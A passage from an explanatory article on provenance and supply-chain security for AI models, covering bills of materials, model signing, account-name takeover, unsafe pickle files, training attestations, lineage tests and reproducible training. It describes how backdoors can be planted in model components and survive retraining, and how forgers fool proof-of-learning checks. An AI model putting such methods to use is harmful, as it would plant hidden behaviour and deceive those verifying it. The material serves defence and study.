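| Encoder | Licence | Unknown | Yes, OpenAI has no separate licence statement for the weights |
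| Connector | Hash | Value from the publisher's page | Only against the publisher's own figure |
| Connector | Properties | Two layers, about 21 million weights | Yes, by opening the file |
| Connector | Lineage | Trained from scratch for CLIP and Vicuna-7B | No, taken on trust |
| Connector | Training | Public captions, standard loss function | No, taken on trust |
| Language model | Hash | Value published with Vicuna-7B | Yes, until the developer merges the adapter into it |
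| Language model | Lineage | Fine-tuned from Llama | Partly, by comparing its weights with Llama's |
| Adapter | Lineage | Trained on Vicuna-7B | Partly, because the matrix sizes must fit |
| Adapter | Training data | 20,000 questions about photographs | No, taken on trust |
| vLLM | Version | 0.12.0 | Yes, and a program can match it with CVE records |

Most of the entries that the developer can check describe the files as they are now. The entries that the developer must take on trust describe how the files were made, and an attacker would lie in these. If the connector's publisher had planted a backdoor using Wang and colleagues' method, only the training entry would have to be false. A signature on the list would show who vouched for the entries but would not guarantee that they were true.

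No entry in a bill of materials describes hidden behaviour. The G7 list includes an element for security metrics, where a producer could report test results, but a backdoored component can do well in any test that lacks the trigger. Friedman and Leiserson, who want AIBOMs to become standard, accept that an AIBOM lists a system's components and cannot fully capture how the system behaves.

Entries marked "unknown" or "unpublished" are still useful because the developer can see what to ask the publisher, and a customer can decide whether the gaps are acceptable.

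### What automatic tools manage to fill in

A developer with many models would have a program compile the list, and the program depends heavily on what publishers have written. Publishers can write almost nothing about the encoder. Software generated the model card on Hugging Face's *clip-vit-large-patch14-336* page, and nobody completed it. According to the card, the model was "trained from scratch on an unknown dataset". The sections on the model's description, intended uses and training data contain only "More information needed".

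Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much a program can recover from such pages. They took the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from a snapshot of 2.9 million on Hugging Face, and generated an AIBOM for each with a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool also scores each AIBOM's completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31, and the highest was 68.70.

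| Category | Points available | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57, but the mean is lower because the tool deducts points when several important fields are missing. Even the lower figure is generous, because every model gets 20 points for required fields that the tool fills in without any information about the model: the format's name and version, and the AIBOM's own serial number and version. Models averaged 37 of the remaining 80 points before deductions.

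Only 39% of the AIBOMs (38,542) listed any dataset. Nearly all had a description, but just 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Of the 3,090 models that take images and text and produce text, about a third had a dataset listed, so these multimodal models were no better documented than the rest.

None of the AIBOMs contained information about training. The tool is probably partly responsible, since it is unlikely that none of these publishers had written anything about training. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected which fields were present. Their results are better evidence of what this tool can collect automatically than of what publishers disclose.

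The reported fields include neither a hash of the weights nor the model's lineage, which would be two of the most useful entries if somebody found a backdoor. The score also depends only on whether fields have content, so a publisher who invented a dataset would score higher than one who left the field blank.

### Why matching works poorly for weights

Names are less stable for models than for software packages. Hugging Face hosts two more models named *clip-vit-large-patch14-336* under other accounts, each with the same uncompleted card. They may be innocent copies, but readers can't tell from the name and card alone. A full address that includes the account would distinguish them if everyone recorded it.

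Hashes distinguish files well, but they also differ between versions of the same model. OpenAI's original encoder file is 934 megabytes. The company's Hugging Face repository, *clip-vit-large-patch14-336*, has two more versions of the encoder, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow, the two main software libraries for neural networks. Each is 1.71 gigabytes, probably because it stores every weight in 32 bits where the original uses 16. The three files have different hashes, so a warning about one would not match an AIBOM that listed another. An attacker could exploit this by very slightly changing one of a connector's 21 million weights, which would produce a new hash and leave the backdoor intact.

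Recompiling a program changes its hash too, but software matching relies mainly on names and versions, which recompiling leaves unchanged. For weights, the nearest equivalent is a lineage record that connects each derivative to its source, and publishers supply it voluntarily. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains that Hugging Face's field for a model's parent is optional and unverified, and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models document no parent. Declared origins can also be false. In 2024, a vision-language project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

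With so many gaps in AIBOMs, developers cannot use them to rule out compromised components in the way CISA intends. An AIBOM may not mention a compromised encoder because the system doesn't use it, or because the system uses a fine-tuned version whose publisher didn't name the original.

There also appears to be no public catalogue of backdoored weights, comparable to the CVE records, to match a bill of materials against. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* attributes this to the CVE Program's scope, which covers vulnerabilities but not malicious components. The company, which sells security products, wants a separate system for AI. NVIDIA is more sceptical about giving CVE numbers to models, and argues that many so-called attacks on models are attacks on the file formats or software used to load and run them. According to Blockchain News, it treats a backdoored model as a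 possible exception but suggests that supply-chain checks might deal with it better.

NVIDIA's argument fits the malicious files found on model-sharing sites so far, but its suggestion doesn't remove the need for a catalogue, because supply-chain checks also require some way to tell users that a particular file is bad. Building a catalogue would be a lot of work. Hugging Face had 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), about ten times the number of CVE records in April. The CVE system is already under strain, and participants at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) described growing workloads at every stage from assessing reports to assigning numbers.

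Existing AIBOM tools treat software and weights differently. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records a hash of the model file and a list of the software around it. The tool looks up each software package in two public vulnerability databases, but doesn't use the model's hash in that search. The paper reports a precision of 96.2% for the matches.

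Model weights are also harder to fix than code. A programmer can correct a faulty line of vLLM and release a new version, but nobody can pick out the faulty part of a weight matrix in the same way. Further training is an unreliable repair, as Wang and colleagues found with their altered connector. If the producer planted the backdoor, users would also have to decide whether to trust a corrected version from the same source.

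The safer response is to replace the component. Replacing an encoder usually means retraining at least the connector, which learned to convert the old encoder's vectors. This takes little computing for a system like LLaVA-1.5, but it would take much more for a large model whose encoder and language model were trained together.

### Recall after a discovery

Even without a catalogue, developers can use an AIBOM to check whether a system contains a component in the news, which would otherwise take days. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency's announcement of the G7 elements, lists a faster response to vulnerabilities and breaches among the benefits. This is realistic for weights too. If researchers found a backdoor in a published encoder, a developer could search for the encoder's hash in seconds.

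With lineage records, developers could also search for a fault in derived models. A fault in the shared Gemma 3 encoder would affect three sizes of the model, and probably anything others had built on them. A fault in SigLIP 2 could have passed into Qwen3-VL and then MOSS-VL. Developers would still have to examine each system the records identified, because later training might have weakened or removed the fault.

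Dataset records would also allow a recall of models that share training data. After the birthday-cake pattern was discovered in an OpenCLIP encoder, an obvious next step was to look for other encoders trained on Conceptual Captions. In Erfan and colleagues' sample, 59,398 AIBOMs name no dataset, so they would not help with this search.

Friedman and Leiserson propose a way to get some of these benefits before everyone agrees on a standard list. Governments and large customers would require AI companies to keep internal records of their components and answer questions about them when a new risk appears. Customers would have to take the company's word for the answers. But the requirement is less demanding than full publication, so companies that guard their training data might accept it.

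### Loading code and unsafe file formats

An ordinary SBOM works as intended for the software that loads and runs a model. The vLLM fault has an identifying number and a range of affected versions, and users can upgrade. NVIDIA groups attacks that run code during model loading with such software faults, because a safer file format or a different loader removes the risk without changing the weights.

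The best-known unsafe format is pickle, which several attacks have exploited. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments the file supplies. A harmless file uses them to rebuild arrays of numbers, but *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can use them to import and call `posix.system`, which runs commands on the user's computer.

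Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids this by storing only data, with no instructions to execute. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the file as a header in JSON, a plain-text format, followed by the raw numbers.

New models mostly avoid pickle. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. But older pickle files are still heavily used. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study in which monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. Publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the repository, according to *PickleBall* (2025), so a repository with a safe file may also contain an unsafe one.

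Developers who need a pickle file can scan it first, but the scanners make many mistakes. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in Qin and colleagues' tests. Their own scanner, DITTO, wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless models in a larger collection and missed none of 92 malicious ones, though the malicious set is small and includes a type of attack that the same researchers discovered. Developers can also use a restricted loader, which allows only approved functions. This is safer but blocks some legitimate models, and one such loader failed on 51 of 252.

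The photograph assistant's encoder is among the older files. In May 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face repository had it as a pickle file and a TensorFlow file, but not in safetensors format. Hugging Face's scan of the pickle file found four imports, all ordinary parts of PyTorch or Python for rebuilding stored data, so the file is probably safe to load.

The file format is easy to check and worth recording, but none of the G7's 13 model elements is specifically for it. A developer can remove the risk from later use by loading the encoder once with a restricted loader and saving the weights as safetensors. The conversion leaves any learned backdoor in place. The new file's hash will not match any that OpenAI has published, so the AIBOM should list the hashes of both files and record the conversion.

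## What signatures, attestations and lineage tests show about origin

An AIBOM entry about a model's producer or training is only as reliable as the person who wrote it, but the developer of the photograph assistant can sometimes get better evidence. Publishers can sign their files. Whoever runs the training can sign a record of each step, or have a chip sign it. A cryptographic proof can show that a training run followed a stated procedure, at least for small networks. If a file comes with no records, a statistical test may still show whether its weights descend from those of another model.

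### How a publisher signs a model

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature can cover a whole release, including the weights, configuration files and datasets. Publishers can use their own long-lived keys or Sigstore, an open-source system that makes a new key for each signature. With Sigstore, the steps are as follows:

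1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file in the release.
2. The program writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the new key to that account for about ten minutes.
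4. The program signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
5. The program saves the signature in a separate file and enters it in a public log called Rekor. The entry is evidence that the signing took place within the ten minutes. Publishers who watch the log can also spot signatures that someone else has made in their name.
6. Before loading the model, the user's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature comes from the expected account.

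The last step works only if the user knows which account to expect, because a program that accepts any valid signature would also accept an attacker's. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to require a specific IBM email address, confirmed by IBM's login service.

### What signing catches and what it misses

If a redistributor alters the connector, the connector's hash no longer matches the manifest and the check fails. The redistributor can write a new manifest but cannot sign it as the original publisher. A hash on a download page gives weaker protection, because anyone who takes over the page can replace both the file and the hash.

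Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, notes that a stored hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the user saved the hash, not that it was ever the right file. A signature shows only one more thing, that the expected publisher released the file. If the maker of Wang and colleagues' backdoored connector had signed it, the connector would have passed every check.

Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before every use. Contrary to Google's claim, this does not guarantee that users "can trust the model" even if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, because poisoned data can still put a backdoor into the model.

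A signature identifies the publisher, who may not have trained the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows an example of a "Signed" badge on a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so its signature would not reveal a change made between training and signing.

Publishers often treat the templates and other small files around a model as editable and leave them unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent the attack.

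Even a complete signature may not match what the developer runs. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) discusses this mismatch in quantized models, compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits. Adapters cause a similar problem. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuned models need new signatures and that some systems combine models and adapters only at runtime. The photograph assistant's developer could check the signatures from all four publishers, but only the developer could sign the combination.

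Users must also trust the signing system. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software-security company Chainguard, describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge signatures for that account indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a malformed public key for which a single 64-byte signature is valid for every possible message, and its handling of timestamps let the attacker keep using the certificate after it expired. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November 2026, the day Chainguard reported the flaw.

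### Who signs models in 2026

Some publishers sign their models, but adoption is patchy. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, tried signing models automatically at upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) presents the Kaggle trial as integration into a major hub, but also calls it an experiment and a prototype, so it is weak evidence of routine use.

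Users seem to check signatures less often than producers add them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers sign models, but that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that can block a model from starting until its signature is verified, though an administrator has to mark the workloads it should cover.

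Hugging Face matters most because of its size. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $12.9 billion (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). If NVIDIA brought its signing practice to the site, signatures could become normal for new models, but someone would still need to sign the older files. OpenAI released the assistant's encoder years before OMS existed, and the developer's best reference for it is still the hash in OpenAI's download address.

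### When someone else takes over an account name

Developers usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, the account followed by the model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the account name again. An attacker could then upload a different model under the same two-part name, and any program that used that name to fetch the original would download the replacement.

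The two researchers, who work for Palo Alto Networks, looked for abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They found several, re-registered one for each service, and uploaded models containing code that opened a connection back to their computers. Both services ran the code. On Vertex AI, this gave the researchers access to a container with limited reach, and on Azure it gave them the permissions of the machine serving the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that used names anyone could register.

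The takeover is harder to notice if the publisher moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and those programs download the attacker's model.

These were demonstrations using malicious code, and the researchers removed it afterwards. An attacker could just as well upload a connector with a learned backdoor. The developer's protection depends on what the download program checks:

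| What the program checks | What happens after a takeover |
|---|---|
| The account and model name | It loads the attacker's model |
| A fixed version, identified by its commit hash | The download fails, because the attacker's repository lacks that version |
| A file hash saved earlier | The check fails |
| A signature tied to the publisher's company email | The check fails, unless the attacker can also log in to that email account |
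| A signature tied to the hub account | The check may succeed |

The last row describes a weakness in the Kaggle prototype, in which the hub signs each model with the uploader's identity on the site. If the certificate identifies the account by a name that others can reuse, the next person to take that name can obtain valid signatures under it. A permanent account number would avoid this.

Software registries have run into the same problem. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that npm, the main registry for JavaScript, had tied publishing rights to a repository's name rather than its permanent ID. npm now cancels such settings if nobody validates them within 48 hours. GitHub permanently retires some old repository names when an account is renamed, including those of public repositories with more than 100 clones in the previous week.

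Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for orphaned models and blocked their deployment. But *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) describes a related weakness in apps hosted on Hugging Face: an attacker could claim the web address of a deleted app and make other websites display the attacker's content.

Attackers can use a similar name instead of reusing the original. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an account called Open-OSS copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and reached Hugging Face's trending list with a program that steals data from Windows computers. Open-OSS could have signed its files under its own name, so a signature would have helped only users who knew to insist on OpenAI's.

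### Signed records of training

An attestation is a signed statement that a certain step was carried out on certain inputs. Software developers commonly write attestations in the in-toto format and follow SLSA, a set of rules for recording how a program was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record includes the builder's identity, the build instructions and settings, and hashes of the dependencies.

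For the connector, the record of training step $k$ could take this form, where $H$ is a hash function:

$$s_k = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\text{inputs}_k),\ H(\text{code}_k),\ H(\text{settings}_k),\ H(\text{output}_k)\big)$$

The inputs would include the captions, the encoder and the language model. The hash of one step's output is also listed among the next step's inputs, so swapping a file between steps breaks the chain. A user can check the chain without repeating the training.

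According to Erfan and colleagues, AIBoMGen generates a signed AI bill of materials (AIBOM) while the model trains, with hashes, details of the datasets and computing environment, and in-toto attestations. This avoids the gaps that appear when a program reconstructs an AIBOM from a model card afterwards. But the user has to trust whoever operates the system. A producer who signs its own records can add a backdoor to the weights on another computer, then present the altered weights as the starting point for the recorded training. The records would be more trustworthy if an outside company ran the training and signed them.

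Attackers can also take over the system that signs releases. In December 2024, someone compromised Ultralytics, which makes widely used image-recognition software. As Nesbitt recounts, the first malicious releases came out of the project's normal release process with valid attestations. The attackers used a stolen token to upload a later batch without attestations. This difference helped investigators work out how each release had been published, though the attestations did not stop the first batch.

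### Records from trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps other software from reading or changing what runs inside. It can hash the code it has loaded and sign the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the training program runs there, the user doesn't have to rely as much on the producer's statements.

Several research systems use hardware attestation. Erfan and colleagues describe Atlas, which combines trusted hardware with a public log to record a model's history, and Laminator, which produces attested "property cards" for models. AICert ties the training configuration, dataset hashes and outputs to a hardware-backed record. All three replace some trust in the producer with trust in the chip, its manufacturer and the code inside the protected environment.

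The user also has to know what that code does. If a producer ran BadVision's training program in a protected environment, the hardware would correctly attest to the program's hash. To discover the backdoor, someone would have to obtain the program and understand its loss function. Examining the program would not reveal poisoned data.

A leaked hardware key does more damage than a mistake in one record, because anyone who has it can use an unprotected computer to sign records for training that never happened. Users cannot tell these records from genuine ones. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) warn in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one graphics processor. The manufacturer can revoke a key it knows has leaked, but that also casts doubt on genuine records signed with it.

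*Breaking Trusted Execution Environments via DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) shows that stealing attestation keys is practical. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, researchers extracted keys from up-to-date Intel machines and used stolen keys to undermine the protection of AI work on NVIDIA graphics processors. Cloud customers might reasonably assume that nobody will open up the server, but that assumption is much weaker when the suspected attacker is the model's producer and the server is in the producer's building.

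### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For training, the producer first publishes commitments, which are like sealed fingerprints: they fix the data and the final weights without disclosing them. The producer then proves a statement of this kind:

$$\exists\, D, r, W_T:\quad c_D = \mathrm{Com}(D),\quad c_W = \mathrm{Com}(W_T),\quad W_T = \mathrm{Train}(W_0, D, r)$$

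The proof shows that there is a dataset $D$ and a set of random choices $r$ with which the declared training procedure turns the starting weights $W_0$ into the final weights $W_T$, and that $D$ and $W_T$ match the published commitments $c_D$ and $c_W$. The verifier does not need to trust the producer or any chip. The proof could hide the training data even though a published encoder's weights are public, so OpenAI could in principle prove how it trained CLIP without releasing its dataset.

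If the OpenCLIP encoder's training pictures had been secret, a proof would still have confirmed that its training followed the declared procedure, but outsiders could not have traced the birthday-cake pattern to those pictures.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 inputs for VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, a single pass over CLIP's training pairs would take about 1,000 years on one prover, even if CLIP were no larger than VGG-11.

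That figure doesn't represent all proof systems. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports proofs in under a second for each training step on 64 inputs, using a graphics processor and an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. At one second per step, one pass over 400 million examples would take about 72 days. CLIP's encoder is much more complex, with roughly 30 times as many weights, and its developers made many passes over the data. Proofs for small components look feasible at this speed, but these results don't show that anyone can prove the training of a full-size encoder at a reasonable price.

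The assistant's connector has only 21 million weights, but its training is harder to prove because the proof also has to cover calculations in the 7-billion-weight language model. That model stays frozen, but to train the connector, a developer still has to run each example through it and send the error signal back through it.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

These methods all need the producer's cooperation, whereas lineage tests need only the models. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models were trained from independent random starting weights. They check whether the models' weights are more alike than that hypothesis allows.

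The connector's middle layer has 4,096 units, and a developer can renumber them without changing what the connector does, provided each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. With random starting weights and ordinary training, every numbering is equally likely, so two independent connectors should be no more similar in their original order than after the units of one are shuffled. In a connector fine-tuned from another, unit 7 still resembles unit 7 of the original.

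Let $\phi$ measure the similarity between models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ be random shuffles. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : \phi(\pi_t(\theta_1), \theta_2) \ge \phi(\theta_1, \theta_2)\}}{T + 1}$$

With 99 shuffles, $p$ is 0.01 if none of the shuffled copies is as similar as the original. For independent models, that happens at most 1% of the time, whatever data they trained on. The method should still detect shared origin after small alterations. Wang and colleagues' altered connector had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the clean one, whereas two random vectors of 1,024 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

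Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open language models and identified every related pair. A thief could defeat the basic version by shuffling the units of a stolen model before publishing it, so the researchers also built a version that first matches units by how they respond to inputs. This second version can find individual copied parts and still works after someone retrains some layers from scratch. It lacks the basic version's exact error guarantee, although its scores behaved like ordinary $p$-values in their experiments.

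*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a test of whether one model was derived from another, for models available only through an online service. The test measures how often the suspect model and its possible parent choose the same next token. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with unrelated models. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the derivations the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones.

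Both papers tested language models. The shuffling test should also work on CLIP's encoder, whose layers also have units that can be reordered, but the version that resists disguise relies on a type of layer that CLIP lacks. Nikolić and colleagues' measure would need replacing because it compares next tokens, and an encoder outputs vectors instead.

*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) describes an older test for encoders. It checks whether a suspect encoder treats the original encoder's private training images differently from new ones, as a stolen copy would. The paper tests this on image encoders, including some trained on ImageNet. Only someone with the private images can run the test, so it is more useful to a company investigating a suspected theft than to a developer checking a downloaded encoder.

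A lineage test could help check the AIBOM entry that lists the connector as trained from scratch by its publisher. The developer could compare the file with other public connectors of the same shape, and a match would show that the entry was false. Finding no match would be only weak evidence that the entry was true, since the true parent might be private or left out of the comparison. A very wide search would also produce many false matches, about 30,000 if the file were compared with 3 million unrelated models at a 1% error rate.

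A match in a lineage test shows the developer which original to compare the file with. It doesn't show that the file is safe, because an encoder altered with BadVision still descends from CLIP.

### Which claims the tools support

None of these tools supports the behaviour claim. For the other three, the support depends on whom or what the developer is willing to trust:

| Tool | Identity | Origin | Process | What the developer must trust |
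|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes | Shows who published the file | No | The publisher's account and the signing system |
| Signed training records | Yes, for files in the record | Yes, if the records are honest | Yes, if the records are honest | Whoever runs and signs the training |
| Records from trusted hardware | Yes, for files in the record | Identifies inputs by hash, but not where they came from | Yes, if someone has examined the code | The chip, its manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys |
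| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes, if the proof covers the published weights | Ties the weights to committed inputs, but not to a person | Yes, but shown only for small networks | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Lineage test | No | Can show descent from a known model | No | The test's assumptions and the choice of models to compare |

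## Reproducible builds and repeating a training run

A signed training record is only as reliable as whoever signed it. A developer who doubts the signer can, in principle, repeat the training with the declared code and data and compare the resulting weights with the published ones. Software projects already check programs this way, partly because one kind of backdoor can't be found by reading source code.

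### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a binary can contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source:

1. The attacker changes the source of a C compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds code that accepts a password of the attacker's choosing.
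2. The attacker makes the compiler recognise its own source too, and insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source once, installs the resulting binary and puts the original source back.

Reading the source code of the login program or the compiler will not reveal the backdoor. The C compiler is itself written in C, so people need an old compiler to build a new one, and the old one passes the backdoor on.

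### Rebuilding a program and comparing the bits

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions can produce exactly the same binary. Many programs fail this test at first for trivial reasons, such as a compiler that writes the date into the file. Volunteers at Debian (a version of Linux) and other projects have spent more than a decade removing these causes.

When several independent people rebuild a program and all get the published hash, an attacker who controls only the publisher's build system cannot have altered the program. A rebuild would probably have exposed the first malicious Ultralytics releases, despite their valid attestations, because the attackers added their code during the build and not to the public source.

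Rebuilding doesn't expose Thompson's attack, since everyone who uses the compromised compiler gets the same compromised binary. David A. Wheeler (2005) proposed a remedy in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose $A$ is the suspect compiler, $s$ is its source and $T$ is an unrelated compiler. Writing $X(s)$ for the result of compiling $s$ with $X$, the tester computes

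$$A_1 = T(s), \qquad A_2 = A_1(s), \qquad \text{and checks whether } A_2 = A$$

$A_1$ has different bits from $A$, because $T$ generates different machine code, but it should behave as the source specifies. It should therefore compile $s$ into exactly the same file that an untampered $A$ would. If $A_2$ and $A$ differ, something other than the source has affected $A$. $T$ may contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this test. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and used it to detect a backdoor deliberately planted in a small compiler.

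The argument for trusting a rebuilt program is that people can read the source, the source and tools determine every bit of the binary, and independent people have obtained the same bits. The binary then contains nothing that didn't come from the source and tools. For an encoder, the source is the training code, the settings, the starting weights and all the data, and the build is the training run. But a training run doesn't normally produce the same weights on different machines, and nobody can read 400 million captioned pictures. Researchers have made much more progress on making training runs repeatable than on inspecting the data.

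### Why the same training gives different weights

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two orders give

$$(10.02 + 13.1628\ldots) + 0.2 = 23.3828144$$

$$(10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628\ldots = 23.3828125$$

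The results differ by about 0.000002. Training programs often convert such results to 16 bits to save time and memory, and 16-bit numbers of this size come only in steps of 1/64. The two nearest are 23.375 and 23.390625, and their midpoint is 23.3828125. The first sum is just above the midpoint and rounds up to 23.390625. The second is exactly on the midpoint, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 23.375, so the difference is now about 8,000 times larger than before the conversion.

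A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different processors combine the parts in different orders. In *HAWKEYE*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how the matrix-multiplication units in two generations of NVIDIA chips add numbers. To add 16 products to a running total, an Ampere chip adds eight, then the other eight, and keeps 24 bits of precision along the way. A Hopper chip adds all 16 at once and keeps 25 bits. The same program can therefore give different answers on the two chips.

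*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Different processors generate different random numbers from the same seed. Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while others keep them. Changing the number of processors usually also changes which training examples end up in the same batch. Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic mode", but it makes a run repeatable only on the same kind of machine.

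Srivastava and colleagues trained a small image network and fine-tuned a small language model on three types of NVIDIA processor, with the same seed and deterministic settings. The weights from the different processors moved further apart as training went on. An auditor who repeats a run on different hardware and gets different weights therefore can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the producer cheated.

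### Accepting a near match

One response is to accept weights that come out close enough. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this approach to settle who owns a model, on the theory that a thief could not produce a convincing training record without doing about as much work as the real trainer. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and records which data went into each step. A verifier loads the saved weights $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts the result if

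$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance. To save computing, the verifier repeats only the steps that changed the weights most.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that forgers can exploit both shortcuts. The tolerance has to allow for rounding differences in honest training, but nobody can model their size precisely, so a forger can hide false steps among them. In an earlier attack, the forger invents a series of saved weights so close together that every move between them falls within the tolerance. That attack needed generous settings, such as 100 steps between saves, and a verifier could stop it by requiring more frequent saves. Fang and colleagues devised forgeries that work under many settings and need a fraction of the computation.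 They also showed that a forger can steer a verifier who checks only the largest changes towards steps that will pass. In their view, nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

A forged record that lists different training data would be the worrying result for provenance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that two acceptable records for the same weights could imply that a model both was and was not trained on certain examples. The publisher of a poisoned connector would want a forged record that leaves out the poisoned examples.

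Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made forgery harder by tying the training run to its dataset. The trainer has to compute the random seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_n \,\|\, r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the hashes of the $n$ training examples, $\|$ joins values end to end, and $r$ is a number the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trainer later changes a single bit of one example, the declared order becomes completely different and no longer fits the saved weights.

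Their other test relies on a model briefly doing better on examples it has just seen than on comparable new ones. A verifier can check whether each checkpoint, or saved set of weights, shows this effect for the data supposedly used just before it. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the test exposed invented checkpoints and could detect a trainer who had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

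The test can't find examples that the trainer never declared, because the verifier doesn't know what to test. Repeating the affected part of the run would reveal them, but only if the verifier picks that part. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect backdoors inserted through a few extra examples or small direct changes to the weights. They tested only language models, and expect the memory test may need adjusting for image models, which often see the same data many times.

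*OVIG* (2026), a newer scheme, compares gradients, which determine how each training step changes the weights. It still allows for the differences that arise between machines when the trainer is honest. Such schemes are useful against a trainer who skips most of the work or uses a substantially different dataset. A backdoor is harder to catch because it may need only a small change, and a verifier who accepts small differences has to show that none of them could be a backdoor.

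### Making the bits match

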